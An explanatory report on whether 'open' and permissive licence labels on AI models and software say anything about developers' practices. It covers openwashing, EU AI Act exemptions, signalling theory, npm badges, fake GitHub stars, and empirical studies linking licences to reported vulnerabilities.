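Jewitt and colleagues suggest that GitHub and Hugging Face lead developers to record licences differently. On GitHub, programmers conventionally put a file named LICENSE in the project's top folder. On Hugging Face, developers usually name the licence in a short block of settings at the start of the model's description, and the site displays it as a label. Under Hugging Face's policy, developers should also include a licence file, but the site does not enforce this. In the audit, 97% of the datasets and models with licence information had it in the description, and 3% had it in a separate file.

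Data from large organisations support this explanation. The researchers examined 462 items from the 15 verified organisations with the most followers on Hugging Face, and only seven had both documents. Ai2 included the licence text with about 5% of its items, although it publishes the full training data and code for Olmo. An institute that discloses so much has no obvious reason to hide the text of a standard licence, so habit seems a better explanation than bad faith. "Washing" is therefore a misleading name for much of what the audit found.

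Comparing the websites does not prove that their design caused the difference. Model builders and application developers may have different training and habits, and the researchers did not compare the same developers on both sites. Changing the upload process would be a good test. Toscano recommends that platforms require developers to select a licence and then check it. If Hugging Face also added the matching licence text automatically, many of the missing licence files would probably appear.

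The audit shows that a permissive label is weak evidence that a developer is careful even about licensing. A developer can add the label in one line without assembling the documents that later users need. But nearly everyone on Hugging Face omits those documents, so their absence does not show that a particular developer is careless about security or users' data.

### Openwashing

Openwashing means presenting a product as open while withholding things an open product would share. The best-known study of it in AI is *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University. They rated 40 text generators and 6 image generators as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 points, including training data, code, documentation and licence.

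They found that developers widely used the term "open source", but that many of the models had open weights at best. Many companies gave little information about their training and fine-tuning data. Companies also tended to announce models in blog posts with tables of test scores, without the technical detail and outside review of a scientific paper. Meta called both Llama 2 and Llama 3 an "open source large language model" when it announced them, and major news outlets repeated the description. The two researchers' work led to the European Open Source AI Index, a public comparison of models, which was last updated in August 2026.

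*MusGO* (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the method to 16 music generators, most of which had some claim to openness, and found a similar pattern. Eleven developers fully explained how they had trained their models, but only one was fully open about the training data. Rights holders own much of the music that such models learn from, so developers often cannot publish it.

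Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, use "openwashing" for a different problem, in which developers market models as open source although their licences are restrictive. Llama has this problem as well as missing information, while Mixtral has only the missing information.

Anyone can check whether a developer has published its data, but it is harder to show why it has not. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that many companies "seek to evade" scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny. They also acknowledge that publishing data can expose a company to lawsuits and help its competitors, which might lead it to withhold the data whatever label it used. The charge of openwashing does not depend on the company's motive, because the label can mislead buyers either way.

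### What developers gain from the label

A company that calls its model open source benefits from the reputation that earlier projects built by sharing their work. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that people associate the term with transparency and freedom, so the company gains trust without disclosing much. They compare this with fair-trade coffee, where they say large companies adopted the label and weakened its standard. They also worry that funders will have less reason to support fully open projects if partly open ones get the same credit.

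The label can also help a model spread. Outside developers who adopt a model write tools for it and publish improved versions, which make it more useful to everyone else. Toscano notes that the custom licences of Llama and Qwen use the language of open source, granting permission to use, modify and share the model, but then restrict that permission. One Qwen licence requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for separate terms. The developer can gain users and goodwill while keeping its largest competitors out.

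The EU's AI Act adds a legal incentive. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to do four things: keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it meets all of these conditions:

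- It releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it.
- It makes the weights and other parameters public, together with information about the model's architecture and use.
- The model does not pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

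These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act allows the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

When the Act was still a draft, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that the exemption would give companies a strong reason to seek open-source status while disclosing little about their data. The final text partly confirms this. Batlle-Roca and colleagues observe that the list of what a developer must make public does not mention training data. A company could therefore qualify for the exemption with a permissive licence, open weights and some documentation, without meeting OSAID 1.0. It must still publish a summary of its training content, and Article 53's duties apply in full to the most capable models, however open they are.

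The exemption also does not explain every use of the label. According to Smith and colleagues, the EU does not recognise Llama 2 as open source. Calling it open source was therefore unlikely to reduce Meta's legal duties, and reputation and adoption are more plausible motives. The term may become more politically valuable in Europe. *The EU Open Source Policy* (Muto, 2026) describes the Open Source Strategy that the Commission published on 3 June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty.

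### Meta's reply

When OSI released its definition in October 2024, Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI, and that older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models. Smith and colleagues, who include an OSI employee, also write that no single definition has won general agreement, though they regard OSI's as influential. RedMonk argues that nobody should apply the term "open source" to AI at all.

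This reply works best as a defence of withholding training data, because OSI and the FSF disagree about how much data a developer must share. It is a much weaker defence of the Llama licence, which fails both organisations' older software standards. The complexity of language models does not prevent Meta from dropping its list of forbidden uses or its limit on large companies. Meta could also have avoided confusion over a disputed term by using a more exact one, "open weights".

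### How users of local models judge openness

Many people who use these models know the label is inaccurate but value the models anyway. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and chose heavily discussed threads from the 23 most relevant topics. The paper gives the final sample as 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another. One researcher classified the discussions by theme and reviewed the results with the rest of the team.

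The researchers call members who defend a strict meaning of open source "purists". Some purists want the weights, code and training data released so that others can rebuild the model. Others apply the old software definition literally. They compare the weights to a program's icons, which users can replace with their own, and conclude that a system is open source if the code that runs the model is open. On that view, a developer could keep the weights private and still use the label.

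"Pragmatists" cared more about what they could do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" because hardly anyone could afford to retrain the model, and considered the weights far more valuable. Pragmatists pointed out that the commercial limits in restrictive licences rarely affect individuals or ordinary businesses. Some thought critics should be more grateful to Meta because its models had made so many other projects possible. They accepted that companies release models for commercial reasons, as long as both sides benefited.

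Members said they used open models to work offline, avoid unannounced changes to an online service, and remove safety filters they disliked. One member needed to keep therapy patients' information private. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service. The main drawbacks were difficult installation and weaker performance.

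Lee and colleagues conclude that these users judge openness by what a model lets them do, and they ask critics to be more precise about what counts as openwashing. They cannot say how common each view is, because they selected busy threads and did not count purists and pragmatists. The users are also unusually well informed. They discuss missing data and licence limits in detail, so the word "open" is unlikely to mislead them. But a newcomer or a company's purchasing manager may not know what to look for.

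## When a label carries information about practice

The permissive-washing audit found that a permissive label is weak evidence of care about licensing, but people may still hope it reveals something about how a developer works. Economists have studied the same problem in other markets, where sellers know their own quality and buyers must judge it from outside. They found that a sign separates good sellers from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to produce.

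### Spence's model

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see their education, which takes money, time and effort to acquire.

In Spence's example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger ones are worth 2. Education does not change what anyone is worth. A level y of education costs a weaker applicant y, but a stronger one only y/2. The employer believes that applicants with an education level of at least y* are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1, and pays wages to match.

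- A weaker applicant gets 1 without the education and 2 − y* with it, and so does without if y* is more than 1.
- A stronger applicant gets 1 without it and 2 − y*/2 with it, and so acquires it if y* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's belief is correct. If the requirement were only 0.5, weaker applicants would get 1.5 by meeting it. Everyone would then acquire the education, so the employer could learn nothing from it.

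A high cost alone does not make a sign informative. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice. Spence adds that a sign can be informative about one kind of ability and not another, because its cost may fall as the first rises but be unrelated to the second.

Adding an Apache-2.0 label takes careful and careless developers the same few seconds. A company that opens a valuable product may give up a lot of revenue, but the loss is the same whether the company is careful or careless. Careless developers may risk more damage to their reputations, because they would be publishing sloppy code, but this would discourage them only if they expected competent people to read it.

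In Spence's model, the employer also learns how productive workers are after hiring them. People who use AI tools get much less of this feedback. Someone could use a coding assistant for years without finding out that its developer stored their prompts carelessly, so a mistaken belief about what "open" implies can last a long time.

### Conventional and assessment signals

Researchers who apply this theory to software distinguish two kinds of signal. An assessment signal is hard to show without having the quality it indicates. A conventional signal has meaning only because people agree on it, so anyone can use it. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (Calefato, Quaranta and Lanubile, 2023) gives the example of a gym, where lifting a heavy weight is an assessment signal of strength and owning a gym T-shirt is a conventional one.

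When an owner attaches a licence label, that act itself grants permission for reuse, whatever the owner's motives or habits. The main exception is when a developer does not hold the necessary rights, as with the Apache-2.0 labels on models derived from Llama.

The licence does not cover security or privacy, so for these the label is at best a conventional signal. A careless developer can benefit from the reputation of earlier free software projects by adding a licence file.

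### The npm badge study

npm is a public collection of packages, which are pieces of JavaScript code that programmers reuse in their own programs. Many packages display badges, small images on the project's front page that show such things as test results or the licence. In 2018 Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, in *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, examined whether packages with badges really had the qualities that the badges advertised.

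The researchers began with all 512,834 packages on npm in July 2017 and kept the 294,941 that had adequate records and a GitHub project they could copy. They found 88 kinds of badge and sorted the common ones by how they work:

- Some report the result of a real analysis, such as whether the code passes its tests, how much of it the tests cover, or whether the package relies on outdated code. The researchers class these as assessment signals.
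- Some repeat a fact that is easy to look up, such as the version number.
- Some are static statements that no service checks. Licence badges belong here, along with badges that invite contributions.

They also surveyed 32 maintainers and 57 contributors. Among maintainers, 88% considered badges in general a sign of quality, compared with 53% of contributors.

For most qualities, the team then compared packages with and without a badge, checked whether the badge added information beyond stars, downloads and similar figures, and followed packages for nine months before and after they adopted a badge.

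The clearest result was that 93.5% of packages with a quality-assurance badge had test code, while the researchers could find none in 39.3% of all packages. After adjusting for other visible differences, they estimated that packages with the badge had 18 times the odds of having tests. Among packages with tests, those with the badge had test suites 18.3% larger.

The results were less striking for dependencies, the outside packages that a package relies on. Packages with badges that track dependencies had 27% higher odds of having them all up to date. "Information" badges, which include those for version numbers, licences and coding styles, were also associated with higher odds. The paper reports a 17% increase, although the coefficient in its table works out at about 12%. *Badges on npm packages*, the team's summary, notes that information badges did slightly better than dependency-tracking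 badges in a comparison without adjustments.

The difference between the two kinds of badge became clearer over time. Packages that adopted any badge updated their dependencies at around the time they added it, then gradually fell behind again. Those with a dependency badge fell behind about 80% more slowly. Trockman and colleagues suspect that maintainers often add badges during a general clean-up, which would explain why even a badge that only makes a statement carried some information. They report similar results for the number of known vulnerabilities, but omitted them for lack of space.

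Projects with a badge advertising support took 30.2% longer to close reported problems, after adjustment for the number of problems and other differences. Most of these badges were static links to a chat room, and the researchers guess that some requests were resolved there without appearing in their data.

Overall, badges backed by live checks tracked the advertised qualities better than statements did, but the advantage was large only for whether tests existed at all. Adding badges to the model of up-to-date dependencies raised the share of variation it explained from 17.3% to 17.4%. The study is also correlational and cannot separate the effect of a badge from that of the testing service behind it.

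The study provides no separate result for licences. Only 2.1% of packages displayed a licence badge, and the team analysed licence badges together with version badges, which were ten times as common. They classed licence badges as static based on how the badges work, not on measurements of the practices of developers who use them.

An automatically calculated badge is still unreliable if it measures the wrong thing. GitHub awards badges to individual developers for their activity on the site. Calefato and colleagues studied about 6,000 developers and found that only one of five such badges, the one suggesting popularity, reliably indicated the quality it seemed to.

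### Purchased stars

GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show approval, and many people check the star count when choosing software. Starring a project takes one click, and merchants sell stars in batches. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports prices of $0.10 to $2 per star in July 2024.

The researchers built a program, StarScout, that searches GitHub's public activity records for two suspicious patterns. In one, an account stars a single project and then does almost nothing else. In the other, a group of at least 50 accounts repeatedly stars the same projects within 30 days of one another. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars between July 2019 and December 2024, then narrowed the results to 18,617 projects where such stars arrived in a spike and made up a substantial share of the project's total.

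Public records can't prove that a given star was bought, but StarScout seems good at finding suspicious projects. About 90% of the 18,617 projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. It also found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. The problem grew quickly, and about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024 appeared to have run a fake-star campaign.

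Most of the deleted projects had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably bait for malware. Among the projects that GitHub had not deleted, AI was the largest category apart from spam and phishing. Many of these AI projects were start-up products or code for academic papers. The practice continued after the study ended, and in June 2026 Mascellino's *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* described a cryptocurrency-stealing program promoted with fake stars.

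Buying stars does not seem to help a project for long. He and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months, it was associated with slightly fewer real stars. They caution that inexperienced maintainers might both buy stars and fail to attract users, which would produce the same pattern. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment that manipulated star counts on GitHub, reports no impact on downloads.

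*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of frameworks for building AI agents, flagged as suspicious 27.7% of the 146,655 GitHub stars of Langflow, one of the most popular frameworks. Most of the flagged stars came from accounts created on the same day. Someone may have bought them, but beginners who joined GitHub because they had heard about Langflow would produce the same pattern.

A sign that was once hard to produce can also become easy. A record of accepted contributions used to require programming skill and many hours of work. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, a maintainer's complaint, Neil (2026) describes how people can now ask an AI model to pick projects, find faults and submit repairs, without using the projects or caring about them. If weak and strong programmers can produce the same record with the same small effort, it no longer helps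 employers tell them apart.

A licence label is usually accurate about permission to reuse, unlike a bought star, which misrepresents a project's popularity. Mistakes come from the further conclusions people draw from the label.

### How far a sign should change an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign changes the chance that a tool is well run. For tools with the sign, that chance is the number of well-run tools that have it divided by the number of all tools that have it.

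Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 AI tools are well run, meaning that their developers fix vulnerabilities promptly and handle users' data carefully. In this example, 80% of the well-run tools and 70% of the rest have an open licence label. A more demanding sign, such as a recent independent security audit, is present for 60% of the well-run tools and 15% of the rest.

| Sign | Well-run tools with it | Other tools with it | Chance of being well run if the sign is present | Chance if it is absent |
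| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open licence label | 240 of 300 | 490 of 700 | 240/730, about 33% | 60/270, about 22% |
| Independent audit | 180 of 300 | 105 of 700 | 180/285, about 63% | 120/715, about 17% |

Without any information about a particular tool, a reader would estimate a 30% chance that it is well run. The label raises that estimate by only three points because it is nearly as common among other tools (70%) as among well-run ones (80%). The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is about 1.1 for the label (80/70) and 4 for the audit (60/15). If both groups used the label equally often, it would not change the estimate.

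In this example, a missing label is more informative than a label because most tools are labeled. A missing label lowers the estimate by eight points. The real rates for AI tools are unknown and may differ between security and privacy.

An open licence would be stronger evidence of good practice if openness led to good practice or attracted developers who already followed it. Conscientious developers might prefer free licences, outsiders might find faults in published code, or developers might behave better because users are free to take a copy and leave.

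### Selection: do conscientious developers choose free licences?

The selection argument has three premises:

1. Some developers care more than others about the people who use their software.
2. Those developers choose free licences more often.
3. The same concern leads them to protect users' security and data.

If all three hold, the label carries information about practice even when nobody reads the code. The first is hardly in doubt, but the second is difficult to establish because developers choose licences for many reasons.

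The economists Lerner and Tirole, in *The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (2005), modelled this choice. In their model, an owner opens a program if some available licence satisfies

p(c) × [a + c + βπ(c)] ≥ V

Here c measures how strictly the licence requires others to share their changes, so it is high for the GPL and low for permissive licences. The value a is the project's appeal apart from money, π(c) is the profit from related products, and β is the weight the owner gives to profit. The function p(c) is the chance that outside programmers will join, and V is what the owner would gain by keeping the program proprietary. Strict terms reduce profits but reassure contributors that no company will take their work into a closed product.

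Two consequences count against the selection argument. First, owners are more likely to open a program when V is low, for instance because a rival dominates the market. People who spoke to Lerner and Tirole told them that companies often open products that lag behind a competitor's. Second, if programmers distrust an owner, as they might distrust a corporation, that owner may need to use strict copyleft. The license could then be a response to that distrust, even though it looks like a commitment to users' freedom.

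Lerner and Tirole compared the model with nearly 40,000 projects listed in May 2002 on SourceForge, then the leading site for open-source projects. The GPL covered 72% of them. They estimated that programs for ordinary users were 23% more likely to have GPL-style licences than programs for developers. They explain that programmers gain less recognition from work their peers will not read, so such projects need stricter terms to attract them. The licences of 51 former corporate products also tended to be stricter, but the difference was not statistically significant.

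Projects under GPL-style licences had fewer registered developers on average, 2.7 against 3.5 for the others. (The article's introduction has this reversed, but its abstract and data both give the lower figure for GPL-style projects.) Strict licences therefore did not come with more people to maintain the code, although a project's weak appeal may explain both the choice of the GPL and the smaller number of contributors.

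These data are old, and the study did not measure security or privacy. It shows that a project's audience and commercial setting help to explain its licence, so less of the choice can be attributed to conscience. Lerner and Tirole accept that some people choose the GPL purely on principle. Their results were similar when they excluded projects under the GPL and its main permissive rival, the BSD licence, but this does not show how common principled choices are.

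The third premise is weaker still. A person can believe strongly in users' right to change software but lack the skill or time to make that software secure. And if buyers started to trust free licences as a sign of care, careless developers could adopt them with almost no effort or expense, just as weaker applicants in Spence's model would acquire education if the requirement were too low.

### Inspection: do outsiders find the faults?

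The inspection argument relies on open-source advocates' prediction that people who can read code will find its faults, so the developer's character matters less. Developers who expect outsiders to read their code may also take more care from the start.

This works only if the published code includes the faulty part and matches the program people actually run. Someone with the right skills must examine the code, the developer must respond, and users must install the fix.

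Reading code takes time, while the benefit goes to everyone, so each user has a reason to leave it to others. Popular projects can overcome this because companies that depend on them may pay for reviews, and researchers gain recognition for finding serious faults. A small tool with the same licence may have no outside readers. Attackers can also read the code, and if they find a fault first, they can use it to harm users.

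AI tools add further difficulties because nobody can read a model's weights line by line, and outsiders cannot see what a company does on its servers with the prompts it receives. Code can also change after people have examined it. He et al. describe a project that looked like ordinary machine-learning code until someone added a link to malware six months after the project was created.

The fake-star study is a good example of successful inspection, and it was possible because GitHub publishes detailed records of activity on its site. The researchers reported 130 phishing projects, all of which later became inaccessible. They relied on access to data rather than an open licence. Similarly, a company can let people read its code under terms that forbid reuse, and a technically skilled user can often watch where a closed program sends data. An open licence helps most after someone finds a fault,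 because it lets them publish a repaired version if the developer does nothing.

### Exit: does the freedom to fork discipline developers?

The exit argument depends on that permission. If a developer starts collecting users' data or neglects security, others can copy the code and continue the project without that developer. A developer that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to behave well, and the threat may be enough even if nobody carries it out.

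The legal side of this argument is fairly strong. Lerner and Tirole explain that project leaders can change the licence for new versions, but probably cannot impose the change on people who already have the code under the old one. Where thousands of contributors each hold the copyright in their own part, as with Linux, changing the licence would probably require everyone's consent.

Forking is a weaker safeguard in practice. Users have to notice a problem before they can leave, and quiet misuse of data is hard to notice. Someone must then be willing to maintain the fork for years. Lerner and Tirole add that the prospect of competing, incompatible versions may discourage people from contributing. Most users cannot maintain a fork themselves, so they must find a group that can and judge whether it is more careful than the original developer.

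The threat of a fork also works only on developers who would lose something from it. A company that sells services around its tool may fear a fork, but a volunteer who has lost interest in a project may welcome one.

The freedom to fork is most useful for programs that run entirely on the user's machine. A fork of a coding assistant's client does not include the company's servers or any proprietary model they run, so its maintainers must find another model and persuade users that it is good enough. Users who switch also cannot take back prompts they have already sent.

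## Whether licence type predicts security

If careful developers preferred open licences, or outsiders reliably found the faults in published code, openly licensed programs should be safer on average. Researchers have looked for patterns of this kind in records of security flaws. Their results bear on three comparisons that people often confuse:

- open against closed (proprietary) code
- copyleft against permissive licences
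- licensed against unlicensed projects, where the code is public in both cases

A result from one comparison of licence types does not apply to the others. For example, if projects under the GPL had fewer flaws than projects under the MIT License, a buyer would still not know how either group compares with proprietary software.

### Reported flaws and actual flaws

Most of the studies count reported vulnerabilities, often entries in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of known security flaws. A program's count depends on more than the quality of its code:

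reported flaws = existing flaws × share that people find × share of those that they publish

In an invented example, a popular library has 20 flaws and an obscure one has 40. People find half of the flaws in the popular library but only a tenth of those in the obscure one, and they publish everything they find. The popular library then has 10 reported flaws and the obscure one has 4, even though the obscure one has twice as many flaws in total.

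The share of known security problems that people publish can also be low. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to models there. A classifier they trained identified 312,868 as security-related, and these grew far faster than formal CVE reports. They tested the classifier on only 100 posts, and a discussion is not a confirmed vulnerability, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But counting only CVEs in AI projects probably misses many problems that developers already know about.

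### Open against closed code

Counts of reported flaws are least reliable for comparing open and closed programs. A company that finds a flaw in its own closed program can repair it in the next version and tell nobody. An open-source maintainer can keep quiet too, but the repair is visible in the public code. Many tools for measuring security practice also need a public repository (the online folder that holds a project's code and history), so they do not work on closed programs.

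Researchers could measure how long bugs take to fix instead of counting them. *The Determinants of Open Source Quality* (Popovici, 2007) takes this measure from earlier work by Kuan, who argued that a long list of bugs may only mean that people discover them more often. But using it for this comparison would require repair dates from companies that have little reason to release them.

Open and closed programs also share code. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, cite an audit of 1,000 commercial projects, in which 96% contained open-source components and those components made up 74% of the code. A flaw in a widely used library thus affects both open and closed products. Developers differ in how quickly they install the repaired version, and that depends more on their habits than on their product's licence. A higher count of flaws in an open-source program is therefore weak evidence that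 it is less safe than a closed one.

### The Maven report

Copyleft and permissive programs are easier to compare because the code of both is public. A University of Waterloo course report by Zhang, Li and Lee, *Characterizing License Practices in Maven Central and Their Relationship with CVEs*, does so for Maven Central, a large public collection of packages used mainly in Java programs. They worked as follows:

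1. They looked up the licences of 278,984 packages and chose the nine most common ones.
2. For each licence, they took the 100 packages that the most other packages depend on, which gave 900 in all.
3. They collected the CVEs reported for these packages over about five years and weighted them by severity, from 4 points for a low-severity flaw to 10 for a critical one.
4. They removed packages that offered both a permissive and a copyleft licence.
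5. For each licence, they added up the points and divided the total by the number of releases.

| Licence | Type | Severity points per release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BSD-3-Clause | Permissive | 1.398 |
| MIT | Permissive | 0.845 |
| Apache-2.0 | Permissive | 0.656 |
| EPL-2.0 | Copyleft | 0.059 |
| LGPL-2.1+ | Copyleft | 0.028 |
| GPL-3.0 | Copyleft | 0.000 |
| LGPL-3.0 | Copyleft | 0.000 |

The LGPL and EPL are weaker copyleft licences that mainly cover changes to the library itself. The report gives the score of an eighth licence, EPL-1.0, only in a chart.

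The gap looks large. Zhang and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the observations and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They report a p-value of 0.036, meaning that if licence type made no difference, a gap at least this wide would turn up by chance 3.6% of the time.

They do not state how many observations they tested, but they calculated only one score per licence, and the p-value fits a test on eight scores. The three permissive licences can occupy the eight ranks in 56 ways. They take the top three ranks in one of these and the bottom three in another. A two-sided test counts both, which gives 2/56, or 0.036. The usual approximate formula, corrected for the tie between the two licences at zero, gives the same figure. If EPL-1.0 had scored above one of the permissive licences, the p-value would have been at least 4/56, or 0.071.

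The 900 packages therefore give only eight data points. With three licences against five, 0.036 is the lowest p-value the test can produce, so any change in the ranking would have raised it above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Two decisions about the data mattered for this reason.

Zhang and colleagues left MulanPSL-2.0, a permissive Chinese licence whose packages had no reported CVEs, out of their test. They explain that the licence dates only from 2020 and that Chinese projects may record their flaws elsewhere. That is a fair reason, but LGPL-3.0 also had no CVEs and was kept in. Including MulanPSL-2.0 raises the p-value above 0.1.

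Removing the packages with two kinds of licence also had a large effect, cutting the CVE count for EPL-2.0 from 881 to 13 while leaving the release totals for the permissive licences unchanged. With those packages included, EPL-2.0 would have scored between 0.57 and 1.43, depending on how severe the flaws were, and would probably have overtaken Apache-2.0. It was reasonable to drop the packages because they do not clearly belong to either group, but the result depends heavily on how they are treated.

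A more basic problem is that the top 100 Apache packages probably have many more users than the top 100 LGPL packages, so more people might find and report their flaws. Apache-2.0 covers about 68% of the packages and LGPL-2.1+ about 1.5%, so the Apache packages were chosen from a far larger group. Dividing by releases adjusts for how often developers publish new versions, but not for how many people examine them. Zhang and colleagues concede that popularity may explain their result. They also suggest that people alter copyleft code more cautiously because of its licence conditions, but they did not test this.

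The report shows that the permissive packages in this sample had more published flaws per release, but it gives little evidence about whether they contained more flaws.

### Licences and the speed of repairs

Popovici avoids some of these problems by measuring how long bugs took to fix, although they are general programming errors and not specifically security flaws. The data cover 1,711 bugs from 317 projects that joined SourceForge in January 2003.

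Developers fixed open bugs at a 56% higher rate in projects that used only GPL-type licences than in other projects. The difference fell to 30% after Popovici adjusted for the number of developers, the bug's priority, and the project's audience, topic, stage and operating system. It shrank further, to between 3% and 20%, when Popovici compared all copyleft licences, including weaker ones, with permissive licences.

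Popovici then asked whether licence choice was endogenous, meaning that something that affects repair speed also influences which licence a project chooses. For example, a project leader who expects difficult bugs may choose the GPL to stop a company from taking over the code. The licence and the repair time would then be related even if neither affected the other.

The standard remedy is an instrument, a factor that influences the licence but affects repairs only through it. Popovici tried two:

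| Instrument | Estimated effect of GPL-type licences | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The human language the project's developers used | Repairs about 39% slower | Language predicts the licence only weakly |
| The licence on the leader's previous project | No detectable effect | Leaders may start similar projects, with similar bugs, each time |

Using language as the instrument reversed the original result, suggesting that strict licences slow repairs. But Popovici also found that German-language projects chose GPL-type licences more often and fixed bugs slightly faster, which points to the GPL speeding up repairs. Popovici calls the evidence for a slowdown "weak, but hardly convincing", and it may be even weaker than that.

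Endogeneity matters most to someone who wants to know whether changing a licence would change the speed of repairs. Someone choosing a tool needs to know only whether the licence helps predict how the developers will behave, and the original 30% difference could help with that even if the licence caused none of it. But the figure comes from small projects in 2003, many with one developer, and there is little reason to expect the same difference among company-backed AI tools.

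### The Scorecard and unlicensed projects

The most useful data for comparing licensed and unlicensed projects come from the OpenSSF Scorecard. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, launched this program in November 2020. It checks a project's repository for signs of good security practice, such as reviewing changes before accepting them. Each check gives a score from 0 to 10, and the total is a weighted average of these scores, as *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) explains. There were 20 checks in August 2025, 18 of which ran by default, according to *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025).

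*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenSSF Scorecard's licence check as a search for a licence file in the usual places. The check does not rank licence types, so choosing the GPL over the MIT License, or the reverse, does not change the score. OpenSSF rates a missing licence as a low risk, with a weight of 2.5, compared with 10 for a critical risk. When all 18 default checks return a result, a perfect licence score adds only about 0.24 points to a total out of 10.

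Zahan and colleagues tested whether packages with higher Scorecard totals had fewer reported vulnerabilities, using 2,422 packages from npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI. Each extra point was instead associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although the score explained only 4% of the variation. The researchers suspect that popular packages have both better practices and more people looking for flaws, but they did not control for popularity. Every package in the study had at least one reported vulnerability, so they could not test whether packages with better practices were less likely to have any.

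A larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), found the opposite. It examined about 146,000 npm packages and adjusted for downloads, age, size, developer activity and number of dependencies. Because the Scorecard rates the whole repository, the study counted vulnerabilities across each repository and its dependencies, whereas the earlier count had covered only the package. Higher total Scorecard scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities and quicker dependency updates. Code review and active maintenance were among the practices most strongly linked to these outcomes, but having a licence was not.

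Scorecard totals therefore seem to be somewhat informative about security, at least for npm, but the licence check probably contributes very little to that. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong et al., 2025) provides some direct evidence. It compared 303 Python projects that had a security policy, a file explaining how to report flaws, with 376 that did not.

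| Scorecard check | Average with a policy | Average without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintained | 7.49 | 4.04 |
| Dependency-Update-Tool | 7.02 | 3.19 |
| License | 9.45 | 9.24 |
| Vulnerabilities | 7.45 | 7.43 |

Projects with a policy file were much better maintained, but their licence scores were almost the same as other projects', and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Nearly all the projects had a licence, so having one could not distinguish the more careful projects from the rest. The policy file is an imperfect indicator too, since projects that had one did no better at clearing known flaws (Vulnerabilities row).

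All these projects had appeared in GitHub's database of security advisories, which are public notices about flaws in particular packages. A missing licence might be more informative among small or abandoned projects and less informative on Hugging Face, where most models have no licence.

Some rating systems count a licence in a project's favour. Albrecht and Reitmann's index for choosing packages includes a declared licence among nine trust factors, which they weighted by surveying ten developers. The index agreed moderately with Scorecard totals, but Scorecard also checks for a licence, and the comparison does not show whether licensed packages are safer.

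### What is known about open AI tools

Two studies from 2026 measured security in AI tools, but neither compared licences.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 AI agents with public code and at least 100 GitHub stars. An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as editing files or running commands. The researchers looked for several overlapping kinds of test:

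| Kind of test in the repository | Projects | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Agents are particularly exposed because they can act on the instructions, yet only eight projects had tests for such attacks.

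Protective controls were more common than tests. Of the 148 agents that could run commands on the user's computer, 137 had an approval or authorisation step and 103 could confine commands to a restricted environment. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a control existed, not whether it worked, and they could not see protections on a company's servers.

All 157 projects publish their code, but 62 of them had no visible security tests, so developers who publish their code can still take very different levels of care. The study included no closed agents, so it cannot show whether they do better or worse. Dai and colleagues call the projects open source, but they did not require a particular licence when selecting them.

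In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools, covering 133 packages. Most of the reported flaws were of familiar types. The most common were code injection (24 cases), in which an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's code, and command injection and the unsafe loading of data (22 each). About four fifths of the advisories had a fix when the researchers collected them.

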